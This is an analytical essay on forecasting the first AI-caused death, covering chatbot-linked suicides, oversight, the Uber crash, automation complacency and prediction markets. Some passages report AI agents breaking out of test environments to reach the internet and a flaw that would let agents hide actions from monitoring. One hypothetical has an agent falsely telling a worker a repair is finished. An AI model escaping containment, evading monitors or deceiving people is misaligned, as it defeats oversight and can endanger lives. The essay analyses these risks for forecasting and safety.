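The last row is probably closest to the truth. Based on a large US government survey, about 3.7 million adults say they made a suicide plan in the past year. About 49,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If all of them had made a plan, planners would have a risk of about 1.3 percent a year, or about 90 times the national average. Counting people who died without a plan inflates this ratio, but averaging over the year probably understates the risk in the week when someone is planning.

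A few dozen lawsuits are no evidence of an excess, because even the lowest row of the table implies more deaths than that in a year. Their small number doesn't show that the effect is small either, because many families never see the chat logs, and most of those who do may not sue.

The same reasoning applies to medical advice. OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. If they have epilepsy at the worldwide rate of about 0.6 percent, about 1,800 of them would die suddenly from it each year, regardless of what ChatGPT told them. Some sudden deaths would therefore follow a conversation about health by chance. Wan's case is more suspicious because she died within days of stopping a drug that ChatGPT had allegedly helped her stop.

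Someone who died may have been talking to a chatbot by coincidence, but coincidence can't explain what the chatbot wrote, so the content of the logs is much better evidence than their existence. The content still needs careful interpretation. Adam Raine's father says that Adam mentioned suicide 250 to 270 times and ChatGPT 1,300 times, according to CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death*. A reply that urges someone to call a suicide hotline also mentions suicide, so the count alone doesn't show that ChatGPT encouraged him. The family's allegation that ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts would be stronger evidence if the logs support it.

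### How to detect an excess

National statistics can't show whether chatbots cause suicides. The number of suicides in the United States fell by about 3 percent in 2020 and rose by about 5 percent in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If chatbots caused 500 extra deaths a year, the total would rise by about 1 percent, which is too little to distinguish from the usual yearly changes.

Comparing the death rates of chatbot users and non-users could mislead because lonely and depressed people may be more likely to confide in a chatbot. Heavy users could then have a higher death rate even if chatbots helped them. Researchers could instead compare each person's chatbot use in the weeks before death with their use in earlier months. This controls for lasting differences between people, but a worsening crisis could both increase someone's chatbot use and lead to their death.

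The best design would randomise who gets a safer version first. AI companies often release new versions to some users before others, so they could choose the early group at random and later use death records to compare the two groups. A study needs about 16/*d*² deaths in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a relative difference *d* between two equal groups at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting a 10 percent difference would therefore require about 1,600 deaths per group. At the average worldwide suicide rate, the study would have to follow about 18 million users per group for a year. About 120,000 per group would be enough if the users all showed signs of suicidal planning, since their risk of suicide is 1.3 percent a year.

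OpenAI has enough users for such a study but would need access to death records, which raises serious privacy problems. Withholding a safeguard that the company already knows to work would also be unethical. A weaker alternative is to compare deaths among heavy users of GPT-4o before and after its withdrawal in February 2026 with deaths among users of other models. A fall in deaths would suggest that GPT-4o had been dangerous, but losing a chatbot they had become attached to could also have put some users at risk.

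Existing studies are too small or lack a suitable comparison. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, psychiatric researchers in Denmark, searched the records of about 54,000 patients for mentions of chatbots and found a few dozen patients whose use may have harmed them, for example by reinforcing delusions. These cases support the claim that the mechanism in Soelberg's case is real. The study can't show how common such harm is, because doctors record chatbot use only if they hear about it and think it matters.

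Some evidence also suggests that chatbots prevent deaths. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, and 30 said without being asked that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. If even a few were right, Replika may have saved lives. But people can't know for certain what they would otherwise have done, and the survey could not include anyone who had died after using Replika.

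Heinz and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial of the chatbot Therabot with 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Symptoms improved more in the group that used it for four weeks than in the group on a waiting list. The trial was too small and short to measure an effect on deaths. Even if all 210 had run the same risk as people with a suicide plan, only about 0.2 deaths would be expected in four weeks. Therabot was built for therapy and staff monitored its conversations, so the results are weak evidence about general chatbots that people confide in.

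So nobody knows whether chatbots cause more suicides than they prevent. As with Autopilot, the answer doesn't affect the date of the first death.

### What this route does to a forecast

Under a definition that includes influence on a person's decisions, the first death has almost certainly happened, even if every family now in court is wrong about its own case. If a chatbot's replies made the difference in one in 1,000 of the 9,400 yearly deaths in the last row of the table, there would be about nine such deaths a year, and the chance of a year with none would be about 1 in 12,000. For the average wait between such deaths to be ten years, the share would have to be about 1 in 100,000, which would mean that people in crisis almost never act on what a chatbot tells them.

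A question about when a death is first recognized as caused by AI could have a very different date. If a press report is enough, the question resolved by 2023, when newspapers covered the suicide of the Belgian man. If a court must find that a chatbot caused a death, the question appears to be still open, and the forecast depends mostly on how quickly cases reach trial and how many companies settle first, as happened in Garcia's case.

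The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who killed himself in April 2026, say the police named his long philosophical conversations with AI as a contributing factor, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). If the police did say that, a forecasting question could already resolve yes if it accepts any official attribution, but not if it requires AI to be the main cause.

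No AI agent caused any of these deaths. A forecaster who counts only deaths caused by an agent's own unauthorised actions should therefore exclude the chatbot cases, and shouldn't use their frequency as a starting rate for agents.

The boundary will get harder to apply as companies combine chatbots with agents. OpenAI began adding a system of autonomous agents to ChatGPT in October 2026, according to Bernard and Hendrix. If such an agent had cancelled Wan's prescription without her asking, and she had died because she ran out of the drug, her death would be agent-caused, but not if the agent had only advised her to stop taking it.

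Agents can also reach machines through people. In the factory example, an agent that can't open the technician's padlock could message a colleague that the repair is finished, and he could then cut the lock off. A death from the restart would count as agent-caused, because the agent misled the colleague, so his act was not an informed choice, and nobody authorised the message. Forecasters who count only the machines that agents control directly will therefore underestimate physical access.

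## What human oversight does to the rate

Human oversight means people watching, approving or interrupting what an AI system does. In the formula *D* = *E* × *a* × *r* × *u* × *k*, it mainly lowers *u*, the chance that nobody stops a harmful action in time. In the factory example, the colleague could have saved the technician by phoning him before cutting the lock. Oversight can also raise *E*, because people give more work to agents they believe someone is supervising.

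### Enough time to act

A supervisor can prevent a death only if

detection time + response time < time to harm

Detection time runs from the harmful action until someone notices it and understands what is wrong. Response time runs from then until their response takes effect.

In a car, the time to harm is often a few seconds. A driver watching the road can react in one or two, but a driver reading a message may not even look up in time.

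In a hospital system, people usually have minutes or hours to correct an AI agent's mistake before it kills a patient. Suppose an agent deletes an order for a blood transfusion, and the patient will die in four hours without it. Once a nurse spots the missing order, the staff need 75 minutes to get the blood to the patient. If the nurse checks the orders every two hours, the staff always have enough time. If the nurse checks every four hours and the deletion happens at a random moment, the check comes too late 31 percent of the time.

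Conversations with chatbots can leave weeks to intervene, as Bowen Wan's allegedly did, but a doctor can't step in without knowing about them. OpenAI could pay people to read risky conversations. Spending ten minutes a week on each of the roughly 1.2 million users who show signs of suicidal planning would take about 5,000 full-time reviewers. OpenAI could probably afford that, but the reviewers would need a way to help people whose names and addresses they might not know.

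Agents that work on computers can do damage in seconds, and people may not notice until days later, as with the attack on Hugging Face. Software that monitors agents and alerts a person can shorten that delay, but only for problems it recognises.

A company can also make an agent ask permission before every risky step. The harm then can't begin until somebody approves the step, so speed no longer matters. But it is difficult to recognise the dangerous request among the harmless ones. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous and an employee handles 200 each working day, they will see a dangerous one about once every two years.

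### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The software had been in control for about 19 minutes and detected her more than five seconds before the collision. The car also had a safety driver whose job was to prevent such a collision. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what happened in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

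| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Standing still or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, not in the car's path |
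| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path, so it planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path, an emergency |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, most of them standing still.

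Even when the software detected the emergency, it did not brake. Uber had built in a one-second delay to keep false alarms from making its cars brake violently. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the safety driver was supposed to take over, although no alarm sounded. After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not to make an impact less severe. By then it was too late to prevent the collision, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

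The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the speed at impact to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

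That left the safety driver, whose phone was streaming a television show. Video from inside the car shows that she looked down towards her phone for about a third of the time the car was moving, including 23 times in the last three minutes. She last looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked only afterwards. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

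The board found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of safety drivers and a lack of measures to keep them attentive. It also mentioned Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

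Visual Expert, a website about human perception and accidents, calls it surprising that the board listed the safety driver first among the causes, since the board accepted that people are very poor at monitoring automation. This is a strong objection for a forecaster because the problem went beyond one careless employee, and replacing her would not have solved it. Uber seldom checked the videos from inside its cars, but it still caught 18 safety drivers breaking its phone rule in less than a year. So in many of its cars, there was probably a high chance that nobody would stop the software in time.

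### Automation complacency

People who supervise an automated system tend to watch it less closely when it usually works, a tendency psychologists call automation complacency. The crash that killed Herzberg is a typical example. The safety driver had completed the same route 73 times with the software in control, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, researchers have found complacency in experts as well as beginners.

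In a 1993 experiment by the psychologists Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers in a simple flight simulator steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system dealt with engine faults. They had to step in whenever the system missed one. Volunteers whose system stayed equally reliable throughout caught only about a third of the faults it missed. Those whose system switched between high and low reliability every ten minutes caught about 80 percent. When volunteers had only the engine to watch, they caught nearly all of the missed faults.

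Even supervisors with no other work may do badly when failures are rare. The volunteers in the last result saw failures several times an hour, whereas someone supervising a good agent might wait years for one. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites studies showing that people can't keep up effective attention for hours. Uber's safety driver had little to do besides watching the car's driving, and she watched something else instead. Hospital staff have the opposite problem. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* notes that complacency also gets worse when people are tired or have too many tasks.

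Other research complicates the link between reliable automation and reduced oversight. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* tested 16 volunteers at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. The researchers expected people's minds to wander more when the automation was more reliable, but found no such connection. *Understanding Is Key* studied railway signallers at work. Those who seldom intervened differed from their colleagues mainly in how well they understood the automation, not in how reliable they thought it was. Some may have left it alone because they knew when it was safe to do so. Low intervention is therefore not always a sign of complacency, although even an expert who has stopped watching can miss an unfamiliar failure.

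If supervisors do become more complacent as agents become more reliable, a better agent can be more dangerous in practice. Suppose a new model makes half as many dangerous mistakes as the old one, but its supervisors miss 60 percent of them instead of 20 percent. The number of mistakes that get past the supervisors rises by half.

### When oversight leads to more use

Uber originally had two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. In autumn 2017 it gave the safety drivers a tablet that made the recording easier and removed the second person. The NTSB reports that this allowed Uber to run more test cars. Safety drivers now had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet, and the driver in the fatal crash had no colleague beside her who might have objected to the television show she was streaming.

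Even oversight that works can bring the first death forward if it leads to enough extra use. In the invented example with 10 billion tasks a year, the hazard was 0.1 expected deaths a year. Suppose better oversight halves the risk per task, and people feel safe enough to give agents four times as many tasks. The new hazard is

0.1 × ½ × 4 = 0.2

The chance of a death in the coming year rises from about 9.5 percent to 18 percent, and the median wait halves. The company could still truthfully say that its agents had become twice as safe, because each task would carry half the risk. But the hazard would rise if use more than doubled.

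But if people would have tripled their use of agents even without better oversight, the hazard without it would have been 0.3, so the oversight reduced the hazard by a third. The effect on the date depends on how much of the growth in use comes from confidence in the oversight. Confidence probably accounts for little of the growth for agents that write emails. But few hospitals would let an agent set drug doses unless they believed that someone was checking the doses, so confidence may increase use most where mistakes are most likely to kill.

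### The reactions of 2026

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *pacing our model development* says the pause did not cover all research, training or products. In September, a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. It said it would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

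OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments. They found several ways to reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before it resumed training. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had also found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*.

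OpenAI also restricted its new model, GPT-6 Astra, to a limited number of organisations at first, with paying subscribers to follow, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*.

AI companies also began to let outsiders examine their work earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it happened much earlier in development. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Experts quoted in the article doubt that evaluators can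 be independent when the companies choose them. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, but Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) argues that this falls short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's promise to match Anthropic.

Governments did less than the companies. Companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The United States and China agreed to share information on the dangers of AI, but President Trump said his country was not going to be "putting on brakes". The companies therefore chose most of the new measures themselves and could abandon them.

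These reactions came before any known agent-caused death, which is one reason to think they will delay the first. Uber, by contrast, made its largest changes only after Herzberg died. It stopped testing on public roads for nine months, then returned with two people in each car, a camera that raised an alert when the driver looked away, and a top speed of 25 miles per hour on a one-mile loop. These changes reduced both exposure and the risk per mile. Stopping the same kind of failure after a near miss would be better, and OpenAI did close real escape routes during its September pause.

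The pauses can have made little difference to the median date. They lasted 25 days in total, so they could hardly have delayed it by more than that, and agents already working for customers kept running. Work can also move to other models. After OpenAI restricted Astra in August, the computing power it gave to models of that class fell by about 59 percent in a week, but the amount it gave to other models rose by about 17 percent, which made up for most of the fall, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes Dan Shipper, head of the AI company Every, as saying that researchers had found the problem more widespread and long-term than they first thought.

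Lasting safeguards could matter much more. If the hazard starts at 2 percent a year and doubles annually, permanently halving the risk per task delays the median from 4.6 years to 5.6. However, many of the measures apply to the companies' own training and testing. A ban on internet access during training does not protect patients from an agent that a hospital has connected to their records. CNA also writes that AI companies present outside evaluators as a way to develop the technology safely without slowing it down. If customers used twice as many agents because of the evaluators' reports, the extra year would disappear.

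The reactions therefore probably delay the first death only slightly, unless the safeguards also cover the agents that customers use. Outsiders could test this with figures from the companies. Since July, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but outsiders would also need the dates of the incidents and the number of tasks to see whether the rate has fallen.

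## Published forecasts and how they have fared

In a December 2022 WIRED article, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and critic of AI companies, predicted that 2023 would bring the first death "publicly tied to" a chatbot. Among forecasts of a first AI death whose deadlines have passed, it is the clearest, and it came true by the end of March 2023.

### The Belgian case

The man, whom newspapers called Pierre, was in his thirties and had two young children. About two years before his death, he began to worry intensely about climate change. He withdrew from his family and came to see technology as the only way to avert disaster, according to *Chatbot convinces Belgian to commit suicide*, an online post that translates a report from the newspaper De Standaard. He confided in Eliza, a character in the chatbot app Chai, and killed himself after six weeks of intense conversations.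 His widow was convinced that he would still be alive without those conversations, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgian man commits suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT*.

The chat logs give her claim some support. Pierre suggested sacrificing himself so that Eliza could save humanity, and the chatbot seemed to encourage him. In their last exchange, which Marcus published in translation, Eliza asked about his suicidal thoughts but did not urge him to get help. Marcus argues that any competent professional would have seen the danger and urged him to. He adds that the widow and a mental health professional both thought the chatbot was partly responsible.

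Other facts make the cause harder to establish. Pierre had a history of psychological difficulties, and nobody can know what he would have done without Eliza. He told the chatbot that he had been suicidal once before, after taking a Bible verse as a sign from Eliza. This could mean that he was ill enough to find such signs anywhere, or that Eliza had already endangered him once. Marcus, who had expected the cause to be unclear, concluded that nobody could fully establish it and that the chatbot was certainly not wholly responsible.

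One of Marcus's readers asked what Eliza had done that Goethe had not. Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* allegedly set off a wave of suicides after 1774, and few people would say that the book killed anyone. Marcus had already replied to a similar objection by pointing to the number of people who use chatbots and the intimacy they develop with them. Eliza also responded to the plan Pierre had just described, whereas a novel's text is the same for every reader. This makes it more plausible that Eliza influenced him, but it doesn't show that he would have lived without the chatbot.

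The prediction came true regardless, because a death is "publicly tied to" a chatbot once someone publicly makes the connection. The widow did so in the newspaper La Libre, which would have been enough even if Eliza had made no difference. People make such connections quickly and sometimes carelessly. The Brussels Times' headline named ChatGPT, although Eliza ran on GPT-J, an unrelated open-source model. OECD's *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* (2023), an entry with an AI-generated summary, correctly names GPT-J but also describes the chatbot as based on ChatGPT and the death as a direct result. The heading in AI Incident Database's *Belgian man dies by suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT* (2023) uses the more cautious "reportedly".

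Under the prediction's wording, a case was also likely to arise by coincidence. At the worldwide suicide rate, 50 million chatbot users would have had about 4,500 suicides in 2023 even if chatbots had no effect. Only one family had to find the chat logs and talk to a journalist. Marcus deserves credit for the timing, though, because he wrote the prediction in August 2022, before ChatGPT existed and when far fewer people talked to chatbots.

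In *A few dark words about chatbots and death*, Marcus later called the prediction "on-target" and paraphrased it as being about the first "chatbot-related death". He was judging his own forecast, but an independent judge would probably have agreed, given this wording. In April 2023 he expected more such incidents, "perhaps many more, hundreds or thousands". That forecast is harder to score because he gave no deadline and nobody knows how many cases have gone unnoticed.

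### Other forecasts that have expired

Two Metaculus questions about AI disasters expired at the end of 2024, and both resolved No. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) concerned a disaster of that size widely attributed to an AI cyberattack. The final forecast was 0.5 percent, from 84 forecasters. *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (Metaculus, 2023) concerned an attack in which language models played an important part, and its final forecast was 0.4 percent, from 132 forecasters.

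Neither question required a death. The accuracy of these forecasts is weak evidence of skill, because people could revise them until the deadline, when there was almost no time left for a disaster. Someone who always predicts that nothing dramatic will happen would also have scored well. The forecasts from 2023, when both questions opened, would be a better test of skill.

Manifold's *Will an AI model kill, or be used by/enable a non-state actor* was about a single death, that of a US citizen or resident by the end of 2024. Its 17 traders put the probability at 8 percent. Suicides didn't count, but a killing did if a model had persuaded the killer. Suzanne Adams's death in August 2025 might therefore have qualified under a later deadline, if her heirs' allegations are true. The question also excluded deaths from malfunctioning software, so a death caused by an agent shutting down a life-support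 system by mistake probably wouldn't have counted.

The closest question to one about a death caused by an AI agent seems to be an option on Manifold's list of AI safety incidents for 2025. Traders put the chance of a "serious incident" directly attributable to a misaligned agent at 38 percent in April and 47 percent in late May. A serious incident meant a death, a serious injury or more than $100,000 of damage. The creator wanted unambiguous proof that the AI had acted maliciously and intentionally, so a fatal mistake would not count.

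Another option on the same list, a fatal accident in 2025 caused by a fault in a car with no driver present, was priced at 60 percent in April and 54 percent in May. Waymo's taxis had driven about 170 million miles by the end of 2025. If they caused fatal crashes at one fifth of the human rate, the chance of at least one in all those miles would be about 29 percent. The chance for 2025 alone would be lower, because many of the miles were driven earlier. Other companies' taxis add to the risk, but a price above 50 percent still made sense only for traders who thought the cars were not much safer than human drivers, or who expected a lenient ruling. Nobody has established that a Waymo taxi caused such a death.

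Gartner (2025), a business research firm, predicted that "death by AI" legal claims would exceed 2,000 by the end of 2026, and Gartner (2026) repeated the figure in April. An Australian version of the original announcement gives 1,000. The known lawsuits over chatbot deaths number in the dozens, so even the lower figure looks far too high unless claims over cars, medical software and other products make up the difference. Nobody appears to publish a worldwide count, so the forecast may be impossible to score. Claims are also a poor guide to the number of deaths, because several relatives can sue over one death.

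### Open questions

No forecasting site appears to have an open question about a single death caused by an AI agent acting without authorisation. The closest open questions are about robots, large disasters or financial damage.

AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, which collects forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold, includes one on deaths caused by humanoid robots. Manifold's *Humanoid robot kills human in Ukrain war in 2026?* (2026) covers only combat. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* is about agents' behaviour but measures incidents only in money.

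Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* and Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* both set the threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion. The last row of the table comes from Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage caused by AI*, a copy of a question by the AI security researcher Nicholas Carlini.

| Site | Event and deadline | What counts | Probability | Date of price | Forecasters |
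|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest | A humanoid robot causes a death by January 2028 | The list gives no further rules | 33% | June 2026 | Not shown |
| Manifold | A humanoid robot kills someone in Ukraine in 2026 | The robot must be in or near combat, and accidents don't count | 6% | May 2026 | 10 |
| Manifold | Loss of control over an AI costs more than $100 million in 2026 | The AI acts against its developers' intentions, evades oversight or does harm autonomously | 25% | May 2026 | 26 |
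| Manifold | One incident costs $1 billion or 100 lives by the end of 2028 | A direct result of an advanced AI's decisions, actions or output, with each death counted as $10 million | 54% | October 2025 | 71 |
| Metaculus | A malfunction kills 100 people or costs $1 billion before 2032 | The AI behaves unexpectedly, and no human negligence is involved | 80% | October 2025 | 141 |
| Metaculus | A malfunction kills 1,000 people or costs $200 billion before 2032 | The same | 40% | October 2025 | 41 |
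| Manifold | AI gets the blame for 1,000 deaths by the end of 2035 | An official report or major news organisation names AI as a primary cause | 73% | February 2026 | 6 |
| Manifold | AI causes more than 100 deaths or $100 million of damage within three days, by 2027 | AI is the primary cause, in the sense of legal or moral fault | 35% | December 2025 | 3 |

The forecast for humanoid robots is the easiest to check against other evidence. If companies ship about 60,000 humanoids in 2026 and 100,000 in 2027, the robots in use will accumulate very roughly 150,000 robot-years between June 2026 and the start of 2028. At the rate estimated for American factory robots, 7 deaths per million robots a year, the chance of at least one death would be about 65 percent. A 33 percent chance implies that each humanoid carries about 40 percent of the risk of a factory robot, which is plausible if many humanoids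 spend most of their time switched off. In June 2026, Accrue, a site that tracks prediction markets, showed a Manifold question with almost the same deadline at 26 percent, though only nine people had traded on it.

The question about Ukraine covers nearly the opposite cases. According to its description, two Phantom MK-1 humanoids went to Ukraine in February 2026 for reconnaissance, and their manufacturer wants human operators to keep control over lethal decisions. The question could resolve yes if a soldier used one of the robots to shoot someone, even though no AI had chosen to fire, but it would not if a robot fell on a mechanic and killed him.

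The two questions with a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion treat negligent supervision differently. The Manifold question's creator wrote that an incident would clearly count if people had neglected to check on the AI as their contract required. Metaculus excludes disasters caused by such negligence. Despite this narrower rule, its forecast is slightly higher than Manifold's, even after allowing for its later deadline. The difference may reflect who uses each site.

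The same Manifold creator plans to cancel the bets on any year whose only candidates are borderline, so the price is the probability of a yes given that the year is clear-cut. If a trader expects a clear yes with 20 percent probability, a borderline case with 20 percent and a clear no with 60 percent, the right price is 20/80, or 25 percent. One commenter wondered whether the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which disabled computers around the world in 2024, would already meet the criteria if ChatGPT had written the bug. The creator was reluctant to blame the AI if a person had reviewed and submitted the code.

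The question about 1,000 deaths by 2035 is based on criteria from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, and its market price is a poor guide to the likelihood of accidents. A trader who bet on yes cited AI weapons in Ukraine. Under the rules, the deaths must come from one incident or a clearly linked chain of incidents, which is hard to reconcile with the question creator's decision to count separate deaths from self-driving cars.

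Three traders, using a total of 86 mana (Manifold's play money), produced a very high average on Carlini's question. They gave a 64 percent chance that the worst three days would bring fewer than 100 deaths and less than $100 million of damage, but Manifold displayed an "expected" 142,000 deaths or $142 billion. Nearly all of that comes from the 5 percent chance they gave the highest option, which has no upper limit.

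### The yearly hazards behind Manifold's prices

Manifold's question about $1 billion or 100 lives has a separate price for each year up to 2030, so a reader can calculate the hazard that traders implied for each year. If *P*ₙ is the price for the end of year *n*, the hazard in that year is

*h*ₙ = (*P*ₙ − *P*ₙ₋₁)/(1 − *P*ₙ₋₁)

On 12 July 2025, for example, the price was 15 percent for 2025 and 34 percent for 2026. The hazard for 2026 was therefore (0.34 − 0.15)/(1 − 0.15), or 22 percent. The table gives the results for that day and for 30 October.

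| End of | Price in July | Hazard in that year | Price in October | Hazard in that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 15% | 15% | 8% | 8% |
| 2026 | 34% | 22% | 25% | 18% |
| 2027 | 45% | 17% | 45% | 27% |
| 2028 | 53% | 15% | 54% | 16% |
| 2029 | 55% | 4% | 62% | 17% |
| 2030 | 71% | 36% | 71% | 24% |

Light trading probably explains why the July prices imply that the danger would almost vanish in 2029 and then grow more than eightfold in 2030, since it is hard to see why anyone would expect that. All six prices were the same in early April as in July, and people had bet only about 100 mana in between. *A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement*, a post about another Manifold question, values 300 mana at about $3 and describes how bets of that size made the price jump when little money was in the market.

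Traders could make only a small profit from the dip in 2029. In July, a bet on yes by 2029 cost 55 and a bet on no by 2030 cost 29, for a total of 84. Together the bets would pay 100 unless the disaster happened in 2030. If the hazard were equal in 2029 and 2030, the chance of a disaster in 2030 would be about 8 percent, so the average payout would be 92. That is a gain of less than 10 percent on play money that could be locked up for over five years.

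Someone eventually corrected the 2029 price. If the hazard were constant between 2028 and 2030, the July prices for those two years would imply 63 percent for 2029. By October the 2029 price was 62 percent, and the number of traders had risen from 70 to 71.

The October price for 2025 still made little sense. With only two months left, a price of 8 percent implied a risk of about 39 percent over a full year, twice the hazard for 2026. A trader could have bet on "no" and expected to gain almost 9 percent by New Year, unless a borderline case led the market's creator to cancel the bets.

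Some prices are logically inconsistent as well as implausible. *Probability of AI caused disaster* found a Manifold series in which traders put the chance of an AI disaster that kills 10,000 people at 56 percent and the chance of one that kills 1,000 at 55 percent, both by the same deadline. The first chance cannot be higher than the second, because any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000. Each question had fewer than 15 traders.

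The average hazard is less sensitive to these errors than the yearly figures. A 71 percent chance by the end of 2030 implies about 20 percent a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a similar event a 62 percent chance by 2050, which implies a far lower yearly rate. But even the average depends on a single price, and that price was exactly the same in April, July and October, so it would be a mistake to treat it as the considered opinion of 71 people.

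### From a hundred deaths to the first one

Most published questions concern large death tolls, partly because a question must be about an event that hasn't happened yet. A question about one death would resolve yes at once unless its rules excluded deaths involving cars, weapons and chatbots. The creator of the list for 2025 faced this problem when a commenter mentioned a man who had used ChatGPT to plan an explosion at a Trump hotel. The creator added an option for another such crime but not for the first, because that option would have resolved immediately.

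A disaster with 100 deaths is also easier to judge, because it would get an official investigation and months of news coverage, while a single patient's death might go unnoticed.

The people who write these questions are often more interested in catastrophes than in a first death. Carlini asked how much damage the worst AI failure of the next few years would do. Scrooge McDuck created a Manifold series on disasters of different sizes because he thought prices on human extinction worked more like opinion polls, since nobody who bets correctly on extinction can collect the winnings (*Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*). Manifold's *Will there be more than 1 year* has almost the same problem. It resolves only if AI kills at least a billion people, and its price of 87 percent came from five traders. Scrooge McDuck's series includes *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?*,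 which links to a question about 100 deaths with the same deadline. The 100-death question stood at 78 percent in April 2025.

The probability that a market gives to 100 deaths by some date is also a minimum for the probability of a first death by that date, provided the definitions match. If an AI agent has a 10 percent chance of killing 100 people by 2030, it has at least a 10 percent chance of killing one. But most of the questions in the table can resolve yes on financial damage alone, without any deaths. A cyberattack that cost $1 billion and injured nobody would meet the criteria on both Manifold and Metaculus.

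Counting financial damage as an alternative to deaths can change a forecast substantially. In February 2026, Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* gave a 3 percent chance of a million deaths by 2030. In June, AI Digest listed a 39 percent chance of a "massive catastrophe" caused by AI by January 2030. That entry presumably refers to a Manifold question that counts either a million deaths or $100 billion of damage, and that includes harm from people misusing AI. Neither number is reliable, but much of the gap probably comes from counting financial damage and misuse.

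Definitions can also differ in other ways. Manifold's question about 100 lives excludes cumulative damage, so it would not resolve if agents killed one patient in each of 200 hospitals. The question would count a disaster that an AI planned after a person told it to cause one, but those deaths would not be agent-caused because somebody had asked for them.

Even if the definitions match perfectly, a price on 100 deaths sets no upper limit on the probability of a first death. The gap between the two probabilities depends on the ratio of small accidents to large ones. Scrooge McDuck suggests starting from a power law, as with epidemics and wars, in which small events are much more common than large ones. In a simple version, the share of fatal events that kill at least *x* people is *x*^(−*α*), where a higher *α* means that large events are rarer. The hazard of a first death is then 100^*α*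 times the hazard of a 100-death event.

Suppose traders agree that agents have a 2 percent hazard per year of killing at least 100 people in one event. The median date of the first death could be almost anything:

| *α* | Share of fatal events that kill at least 100 people | Hazard of a first death | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | 0.02 per year | 35 years |
| 0.5 | 1 in 10 | 0.2 per year | 3.5 years |
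| 1 | 1 in 100 | 2 per year | 4 months |

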